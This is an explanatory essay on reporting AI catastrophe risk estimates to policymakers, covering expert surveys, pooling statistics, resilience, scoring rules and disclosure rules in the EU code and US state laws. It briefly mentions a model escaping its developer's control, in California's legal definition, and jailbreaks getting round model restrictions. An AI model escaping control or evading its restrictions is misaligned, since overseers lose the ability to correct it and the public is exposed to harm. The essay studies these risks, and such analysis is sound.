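# Reporting AI Risk Estimates to Decision Makers When Extreme Outcomes Dominate and Evidence Is Thin

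## What an AI risk estimate says and why it is hard to summarise

An AI risk estimate is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause some defined harm, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, by a given date. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate this probability, so it is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 (certain not to happen) and 1 (certain to happen). Ministers, regulators, research funders and company boards need these estimates to decide how much to spend on prevention, but the estimates differ enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, lists estimates by well-known figures that range from below 0.01%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

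Suppose a safeguard costs 30 units of money and would certainly prevent a loss of 1,000 units. If the loss has probability p, doing nothing costs p × 1,000 on average, so the safeguard is worth buying when p exceeds 3%, the break-even probability. An adviser who reports 5% rather than 2% is therefore in effect recommending the purchase. Reasonable summaries of the same set of opinions about AI risk can fall on both sides of such a threshold.

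### An event, a date and conditions

In September and October 2026, several AI researchers made headlines with a personal "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote of about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, in a sentence that doesn't specify by when (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

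These estimates answer different questions, so they cannot be ranked by how alarming they are. The 70% figure assumes no regulation. Someone who believes it, but also thinks that regulation is 90% likely and would remove the danger entirely, holds an overall probability of only 7%, which is lower than Hubinger's. Headlines usually omit the condition, even though the overall probability depends largely on how likely the condition is to hold.

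Harford recommends tying a forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting, an approach he takes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied how well experts forecast. Waiting doesn't help when the forecast is that everyone will die, but a definition and a deadline are still useful because without them two people cannot tell whether they disagree. Globaia's *How It Could Go* sorts published estimates by at least four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly.

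A date also lets a regulator compare AI with other hazards, because a probability can be converted to a yearly risk only if it covers a stated period. If the yearly risk p is constant, the chance P of disaster within 75 years satisfies 1 − P = (1 − p)^75. A 3% chance by 2100 is then about 1 in 2,500 a year, which Globaia compares with a tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for an existing dam.

### Mean, median and quantile

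When several people estimate the same probability, someone has to combine their answers into one, which is called pooling. Suppose five advisers put the probability of the 1,000-unit loss at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%. The median, the value with half the answers on each side, is 2%. The mean, here the plain average because each adviser gets equal weight, is 9.6%. (In general, the mean weights each possible value by its probability and is also called the expected value.) A board would buy the safeguard if it used the mean but not if it used the median. Both figures are calculated correctly, and it is not obvious which one should guide the purchase.

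Estimates of AI risk have this lopsided shape. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered one version of the question. A minority of high answers pulls the mean to more than three times the median.

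A quantile, or percentile, is the value below which a stated share of the answers lies, and the median is the 50th percentile. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% (the 5th percentile) to 70% (the 95th). Someone told only the median, 5%, would be unlikely to expect such a wide range. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The median also depends on the wording, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives medians of 5% or 10% for three similar versions of the extinction question.

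### The current expert forecasts

The most careful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

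The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for this probability under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median expert's answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), except for the last column, where the experts assumed neither scenario, which comes from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

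| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Suppose the 1,000-unit loss represents this catastrophe happening by 2100. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 20 units and the safeguard is not worth buying. At 10%, the expected loss is 100 units and it is. The minister therefore also needs the probability of rapid progress, q. Ignoring intermediate scenarios, the overall risk is 2% + 8% × q, which exceeds the break-even point of 3% when q is above one in eight. A minister who accepts both conditional forecasts and thinks rapid progress is even moderately likely should therefore buy the safeguard.

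Working backwards from the 5% in the last column to the experts' view of q would be a mistake. Each expert's own probabilities should fit together in this way, but the medians need not, because the expert who gives the median answer in one column may be far from the median in the next.

These figures are much lower than those from a study of 272 experts that MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative published in the same month. But that study counted as a catastrophe anything with more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The study itself, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that five of the risks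 stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations.

The Wave 9 experts also answered a question with a low threshold for harm, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Their median estimate was a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 if it comes at all. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance within five years, though multiplying medians is only a rough method. Much of the gap between the two panels' headline estimates probably comes from what each counted as a catastrophe, so their views may be closer than those estimates imply.

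### What the median leaves out

The median does not reflect how extreme the outlying answers are. If the fifth adviser had answered 4% or 90% instead of 40%, the median would still be 2%. This helps when the fifth adviser is a crank, but it discards important information when that adviser has noticed something the others missed.

A median alone also hides two kinds of uncertainty that readers can easily confuse. Experts disagree with one another, and each expert is unsure of their own forecast. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each kind accounts for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions. A chart of the experts' best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the uncertainty.

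The institute's automated forecasts have the same weakness on a smaller scale. In September 2026 it asked four leading AI models about the same kind of catastrophe and published the median of their estimates, 6% by 2050. The individual estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. If the threshold for buying the safeguard were 3%, a decision maker who relied on the lowest estimate would not have bought it.

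The median expert's 2% or 10% also doesn't indicate how bad the catastrophe would be. The forecast covers both the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, around 800 million people, and human extinction, without showing how the probability is divided between them.

### Skewed opinions and heavy-tailed losses

Losses can have a heavy tail, but a probability cannot. People who write about AI risk sometimes say that the risk "has a heavy tail" without specifying what has the tail.

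A distribution has a heavy tail when its extreme values become rare more slowly than under an exponential distribution, in which each increase of a fixed size cuts the chance of a larger value by the same proportion. Under an exponential distribution, for example, each additional 1,000 deaths might make an accident ten times rarer, so accidents with more than 10,000 deaths would be a billion times rarer than accidents with more than 1,000. Under a typical heavy-tailed distribution, they might be only ten times rarer.

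That difference makes the mean an unstable summary. Suppose the chance that a hazard kills more than x people in a year is 10/x, which is 1 in 100 for 1,000 deaths and 1 in 1,000 for 10,000. Each tenfold range of death tolls then adds the same amount to the mean, 10 × ln 10, or about 23 deaths a year. An analyst who counts accidents of between 1,000 and a million deaths gets a mean of 69 deaths a year, while one who counts up to a billion gets 138. Half of the second mean comes from accidents with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000, which nobody has observed. The median is zero for both analysts, because most years have no such accident.

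A probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far any one opinion can move the mean. Suppose a hundred forecasters all answer 0.1%, and then one switches to 100%. The mean rises to about 1.1%. This elevenfold increase is easily enough to change some decisions, but it is the most that one of these forecasters can cause. Opinions about a probability can therefore be strongly skewed, and can span four orders of magnitude as the public estimates of AI risk do, without having a heavy tail in the strict sense.

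Expected loss is the probability of the event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. Skewed expert opinion makes the probability hard to state, and a heavy tail does the same for the average loss. The safeguard example has only the first problem, because its loss is fixed at 1,000 units. With a real AI catastrophe an adviser may face both, and a better way of averaging the experts' probabilities will not help with the second.

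### Two estimates of 5%

Two equal probabilities can deserve different treatment if further evidence is likely to change one more than the other. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, compares the probability that a coin lands heads with the probability that it is now before noon in a place one has never heard of. Both are about 50%. More study of the coin won't change the first estimate, but a few seconds of searching online will move the second close to 0% or 100%. Lewis uses "resilience" to mean how little a probability would be expected to change after further evidence or thought.

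Suppose one kind of safety device has failed in 100 of 2,000 uses, a rate of 5%. An engineer examines a new kind for an hour and also estimates 5%, but gives that guess only about as much weight as one failure in 20 uses. Each device then completes 20 more trials without failing. The estimate for the old device becomes 100 in 2,020, still 5% to the nearest tenth of a point, while the estimate for the new one falls to 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If a failure would cause the 1,000-unit loss, the safeguard was justified for both devices before the trials, but only for the old one afterwards. A minister who could have waited for the trials would have wanted to know how much evidence was behind each estimate.

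Lewis advises keeping the precise number and saying how far it might move, for instance "12%, though five more hours of work would probably shift it by six points". Rounding it to "about 10%" or "fairly unlikely" loses information without showing how uncertain the figure is. The advice seems right for any number that a large decision depends on.

Agreement among forecasters is a poor guide to how resilient an estimate is. Kauk asked 241 large language models the extinction question that AI researchers had been asked. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than the human researchers'. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. Yet 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have already written. If so, their agreement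 makes the estimate hardly more resilient than the human opinion it repeats.

A steady group average can mislead in a similar way. The expert panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, and again nine months later. The experts' mean rating rose by only 0.2 of a level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). But about a quarter of participants had changed their ratings by more than a full level, some up and some down, and much of that movement cancelled out in the average.

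### The choice of summary

An adviser may have only a line or two in a ministerial briefing to summarise a risk estimate. The mean probability can be used directly in the break-even calculation, but it may be the result of a few high answers. The median shows where the middle of the panel stands, and a range shows whether the experts fall on both sides of 3%. If the size of the loss is also uncertain, the minister may need a tail measure such as expected shortfall, the average loss within a stated worst share of outcomes. A statement of resilience helps the minister decide whether to wait for another study before spending the 30 units. Some decisions call for two or three of these, but each addition makes it more likely that a busy reader will remember only the first number.

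## Match the summary to the decision it will inform

An adviser should choose which risk estimate to report based on the decision it will inform. That means writing down who will receive the estimate, what choice they face, what event the estimate covers and by what date, and which policies the forecasters assumed would be in place. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of one AI model needs an estimate of the risk from that model, while a minister setting a national safety budget needs one for the whole industry over the years the budget can affect.

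Decision makers can easily use a risk estimate that covers the wrong period. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. If a safeguard will be obsolete by 2050, a minister who weighs its price against the 5% figure is counting fifty years of risk that the safeguard cannot reduce.

### The break-even probability

In the running example, a board should buy the safeguard when the risk exceeds 3%, because the expected loss without the safeguard then exceeds its 30-unit cost. For any safeguard that works perfectly, the break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss, here 30/1,000.

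Most real safeguards only reduce a risk. If a safeguard lowers the probability of the loss from p₀ to p₁, the board should buy it when (p₀ − p₁) × 1,000 exceeds 30, that is, when the risk falls by more than three percentage points. A safeguard that stops half of all catastrophes is therefore worth 30 units only if the risk without it is above 6%.

This calculation treats a loss of 1,000 units as a thousand times as bad as a loss of one. A company that would go bankrupt from the loss might reasonably count it as 1,500, which lowers the break-even probability to 2%. The board should make that judgement, so an adviser who thinks the loss is worse than the calculation assumes should tell the board instead of adjusting the probability estimate.

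### Estimates that already assume the safeguard

Suppose the risk is 5% without the safeguard, and forecasters think the government is 80% likely to buy it. If they are asked only for the probability of the loss, they should answer 20% × 5%, or 1%, which is low only because they expect the government to buy the safeguard. The minister sees that 1% is below the break-even point and declines to buy, which leaves the risk at 5%.

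The remedy is to ask for two probabilities, one with the safeguard and one without. A survey about biological weapons shows how much difference this makes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes asking experts for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants were 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, according to the abstract of the study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

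The median expert put the baseline annual risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% on the assumption that AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. An official who saw only the 0.4% might conclude that screening was unnecessary, because the risk is barely above the baseline. But together the two measures reduce the estimated annual risk by roughly 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%.

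Assumptions about technology can go out of date, just as assumptions about policy can. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Assuming AI had this ability, the median expert's forecast was 1.5%, five times the 0.3% baseline, which came from people who mostly expected AI to be weaker than it now is.

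### Five decisions and their summaries

The table pairs common decisions with the summary that each one needs.

| Decision | Summary to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is a safeguard worth its price? | Mean loss with and without it | Buy if the mean loss falls by more than 30 units |
| Does a risk break a legal limit? | Probability of exceeding the limit | A 2% chance of more than 50 deaths |
| How much emergency capacity is enough? | High quantile or expected shortfall | Enough beds for 90% of outbreaks |
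| Which plan holds up if experts disagree? | Range | Buy if even the lowest serious estimate is above 3% |
| Act now or study first? | Resilience | 2% today, but a six-month study could move it to 6% |

A cost-benefit choice needs the mean because the mean weights each cost and loss by its probability. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* expresses an AI risk this way. In its scenario, AI helps plan attacks and raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper converts this increase into 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

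Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, and dividing the dollars by the deaths gives about $8 million per life. A finance ministry can compare the $100 billion with the cost of screening DNA orders, and an official who distrusts the total can see which of these inputs to challenge.

The mean is the wrong summary for a legal limit. A hazard with a 10% chance of killing 100 people and one with a 0.01% chance of killing 100,000 both have a mean of 10 deaths. If the law allows at most a 1% chance of more than 50 deaths, the first hazard is illegal and the second is allowed. A legislature may dislike that result, but the problem would then be the limit, and an adviser can't fix it by reporting a different statistic.

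When experts disagree, a range can show that the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If all the estimates lie between 4% and 40%, they all support buying the safeguard. The five advisers' estimates in the earlier example ranged from 0.1% to 40%, and only the two who estimated 5% and 40% would buy it. If a cheaper safeguard cost 4 units and halved the loss, its break-even probability would be 4/500, or 0.8%, so four of the five advisers would prefer it to doing nothing. A board that saw only the mean or the median would have had little reason to look for that option.

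Whether to wait depends on how far further study might move the estimate. If a study could raise a 2% estimate to 6%, it may be worth paying for, because the result could change the purchase decision. The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision, and it is zero if no possible finding would move the estimate across the 3% threshold.

### The error behind each statistic

Emergency planning shows why no single forecast is best. Suppose a city may need 0, 10, 20, 50 or 400 extra hospital beds in an outbreak, and its planners think these five cases are equally likely. The median is 20 beds, the mean is 96 and the 90th percentile is 400. The table shows the average error from planning for each of these three figures, measured in three ways. In the last column, each missing bed adds 9 to the error and each idle bed adds 1.

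| Beds built | Size of error | Squared error | Cost when shortages count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (median) | 88 | 29,160 | 744 |
| 96 (mean) | 122 | 23,384 | 608 |
| 400 (90th percentile) | 304 | 115,800 | 304 |

Each plan is best in a different column. In the first, adding a bed moves the plan one bed closer to every case above it and one bed further from every case below it. The average error therefore stops falling at the median, where the probability is the same on both sides.

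Squaring the errors gives large misses disproportionate weight. If y is the number of beds needed, a plan of x beds has an average squared error equal to the mean of (x − y)². Its slope with respect to x is 2 × (x − mean of y), which is zero when x equals the mean, so planning for the mean gives the smallest average squared error. The 400-bed case raises the plan because missing it by 380 beds adds 144,400 to the sum of squared errors.

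The last column leads to a quantile. Let F be the probability that the city needs no more beds than it has built. One more bed sits idle with probability F, at a cost of 1, and prevents a shortage with probability 1 − F, saving 9. The city should stop building when the expected cost equals the expected saving, F = 9 × (1 − F), which gives F = 90%. In general, the right quantile is the cost of a missing bed divided by the sum of the costs of a missing bed and an idle one. If a missing bed cost only three times as much as an idle one, the city would want the 75th percentile, which is 50 beds.

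*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out these results for forecasts of any quantity, and adds that no error function singles out expected shortfall in this way. To show what happens when the error function doesn't match the question, Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value by three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and always gave the true mean. An "optimist" always answered 5, and a "pessimist" always 0.05.

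The statistician, who knew everything relevant about the market, had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist and the optimist knew nothing about the market, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist won when Gneiting measured the error relative to the forecast. They beat the statistician on these measures because absolute and relative error don't reward reporting the mean.

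The mismatch is worse for a yes-or-no event such as an AI catastrophe. The outcome is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports x has an expected absolute error of p × (1 − x) + (1 − p) × x, which equals p + x × (1 − 2p). If p is below 50%, this is smallest when x is zero. An expert who believes the risk is 5%, or even 40%, would therefore get the best expected score by reporting no risk. With squared error, the forecaster minimizes the expected error by reporting p. An institute that pays or ranks forecasters of rare disasters should therefore not use absolute error.

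Forecasters also need to know which statistic to give. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that people asked for their "best prediction" may report a mean, a median, a mode (the most likely value) or some other quantile. An expert could honestly estimate the deaths from an AI-assisted attack as zero when giving a median and 10,000 when giving a mean. A request for a compromise between the two would still have to specify which compromise. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) describes a family of them, with the mean and the median at its extremes, and each has its own error functions.

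### What AI laws require

Current rules on AI risk mostly let companies choose which statistic to report. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that covers the most advanced models. Companies can voluntarily sign the code as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 3.4 commits signatories to estimate "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, broadly a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The estimate may be purely qualitative, and signatories may express it as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format.

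The code's examples range from the single word "moderate" to a matrix of the form "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage". Even the matrix may be too imprecise for a cost-benefit decision. A company could report a 1–5% probability of €1 billion to €100 billion in damage. The expected loss would be anywhere from €10 million to €5 billion, so an official considering a €100 million safeguard would not know whether to require it. The code also doesn't specify whether X and Y are the limits of a credible interval, the lowest and highest expert answers, or something else.

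Other parts of the code come closer to what a decision maker needs. Measure 7.3 requires the company's report to the EU's AI Office to compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. This resembles the comparison with and without a safeguard, though the company may make it in words rather than numbers. Measure 7.2 requires the company to describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its case for accepting the risk, which gives the AI Office some information about resilience.

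Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment and for mitigations that fail. A company could meet this by comparing a high quantile of its risk estimate, rather than the median, with its limit. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so two companies with the same evidence could choose very different margins.

Measure 1.1 is more specific about forecasts of when a company's models will reach a more dangerous level of capability. It allows these forecasts to be given as time ranges or probability distributions, and requires the company to state the underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

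Three American states define the harm more precisely than the EU code but are even less specific about its probability. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or the model's escape from its developer's control. The natural summary for such a threshold is the probability of exceeding it within a stated period, but the law specifies neither a probability nor a period.

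Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of their risk assessments and results when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using such models internally, normally every three months. A California State Assembly committee described the bill as "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency", which may explain why it doesn't prescribe a method.

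New York's RAISE Act, as amended by a bill signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text on the New York State Senate's website also requires summaries of assessments and their results without specifying a statistic. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York and California use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical transparency reports.

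Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the definition and requires developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format. The law firm Wilson Sonsini finds no such requirement in the other two laws. The format will be less useful than it could be, because a computer cannot usefully compare one company's median with another's "low". From 2028, Illinois also requires yearly independent audits. The auditors will check whether developers have complied with the law, which does not require any particular statistic.

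All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer whose experts gave a median of 2% and a mean of 9.6% could publish only the median without stating anything false. It is harder to judge whether that would be misleading, because none of the laws sets a standard for summarising a risk. California and Illinois encourage developers to disclose more than the minimum. They could do this by publishing the probability that their model will contribute to more than 50 deaths within a year, with and without its safeguards.

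## Decide whether a number can be defended

A company that published the probability of its model contributing to 50 deaths would soon have to explain where the number came from. Some researchers think nobody can give a good explanation for such an estimate when the catastrophe threatens all of humanity, and that governments should ignore these estimates. The news site Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10–20%. On the same day, it cautioned in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds".

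### The case against using the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a trusted model or a good forecasting record. They think none of these supports estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed many people as the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent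 AI or lose control of it.

Even an estimate based on thousands of past cases may be hard to defend. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a trend that researchers had fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to a death toll equal to the whole human population. The result was a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes human extinction within 50 years. The blogger advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the trend holds over three orders of magnitude of deaths and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the line would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

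A good model can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should occur. The unknowns about AI are technological progress and governance, and no comparable theory exists for either.

*AI Survival Stories* (2026) derives rough probabilities of doom from a classification of the ways humanity might survive. Suppose there are four ways and each has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 16, or about 6%. If all four depend on the same thing, such as governments cooperating, they fail together and the chance is 50%. The classification makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but someone still has to guess how closely the failures are linked.

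An estimate made by multiplying guessed probabilities for a series of steps can be badly wrong. titotal gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed that Trump faced six hurdles and had a 50% chance of clearing each. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking that a candidate who clears one hurdle is more likely to clear the next.

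### Can a track record expose exaggerated risks?

People often trust a forecaster who can't fully explain an estimate but has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record doesn't justify this trust for rare events. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does too, but never forecasts below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

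Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell F from G under the log score, which rates forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. G's floor, ε, is 1%. The two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events, and on those F's average advantage is about ε/4, so over all events it is ε²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast. Luck shifts a single score by around 0.5, and averaging over N forecasts reduces this to 0.5/√N. For the advantage to stand out from luck, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million. Including the constants left out of that estimate gives about two billion. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, Narayanan and Kapoor get a trillion.

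These numbers are so large only because F and G forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, luck affects their scores equally wherever they agree, and about 110,000 questions are enough under the log score. Only about 1,100 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, so a test made up entirely of such events could be that short. Detecting gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions. If G gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent risks that are really one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that result.

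Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong. But their point holds for AI extinction, because nobody can assemble 300 comparable risks, and a forecaster who is good at predicting rare floods or coups may not be good at predicting AI risks. Distinguishing a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 1 in a million would also take about 30,000 questions, even in the easier test.

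Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are biased upwards. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The log score also pushes estimates up, because a forecaster who answers zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. They infer that an unsure forecaster should answer with the mean of their range, which lies towards the high end. A similar bias among election forecasters would become obvious after a few elections.

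### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The best evidence on how unstable the estimates are comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half ranged from 0.25% to 12%, as Narayanan and Kapoor report. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave numbers too close to zero to see on the organisers' chart.

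If the 1,000-unit loss stood for extinction by 2100, the AI experts' median estimate would equal the 3% break-even point, with many experts above it and many below. They disagreed even more about the near term, where titotal shows estimates from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

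A change of wording had a far larger effect than the debate, at least on the public. titotal quotes the tournament report's account of a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. They then asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI to 1 in 30 million. (titotal's own commentary compares the 5% with the 1 in 30 million, which belong to different questions.)

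These are falls by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. The follow-up introduced the examples and the "1 in X" format together, so it can't show which mattered more. It also can't show which answer was closer to the truth, because the lightning example may have pulled people towards tiny numbers and the percentage format may have pulled them towards whole numbers above 1%. Experts who have spent months on a question are probably harder to sway, but the public's median seems to depend more on how the question is asked than on any settled belief.

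Later results give a minister no reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters did equally well overall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers hope that questions resolving by 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk.

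Before the tournament began, some of its organisers wrote that such contests suit existential risk poorly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*).

### When the argument behind a number may be wrong

Very low estimates have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

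P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a scientific report calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the overall risk. That is nearly all of the overall risk, which is about a thousand times the calculated one.

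If anything, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

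The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument used the Earth's survival as evidence, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been around to observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that during those five years.

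The correction barely changes an estimate of 10%, but it lowers estimates close to 100%. For example, someone may have an argument that implies a 99% chance of doom, but see a 30% chance that the argument is flawed. If they would put the risk at 5% in that case, they should report about 71%.

The chance that an argument is flawed matters most when the argument concludes that the danger is negligible. Suppose a developer argues that the risk of the 1,000-unit loss is 0.01%. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 20% risk of the loss if it is, the overall risk is about 2% and the safeguard is not worth buying. If the chance of a flaw is 20%, the overall risk is about 4% and the safeguard is worth buying. The decision depends almost entirely on the chance of a flaw and the risk of the loss if there is one, and the developer's calculation leaves out both.

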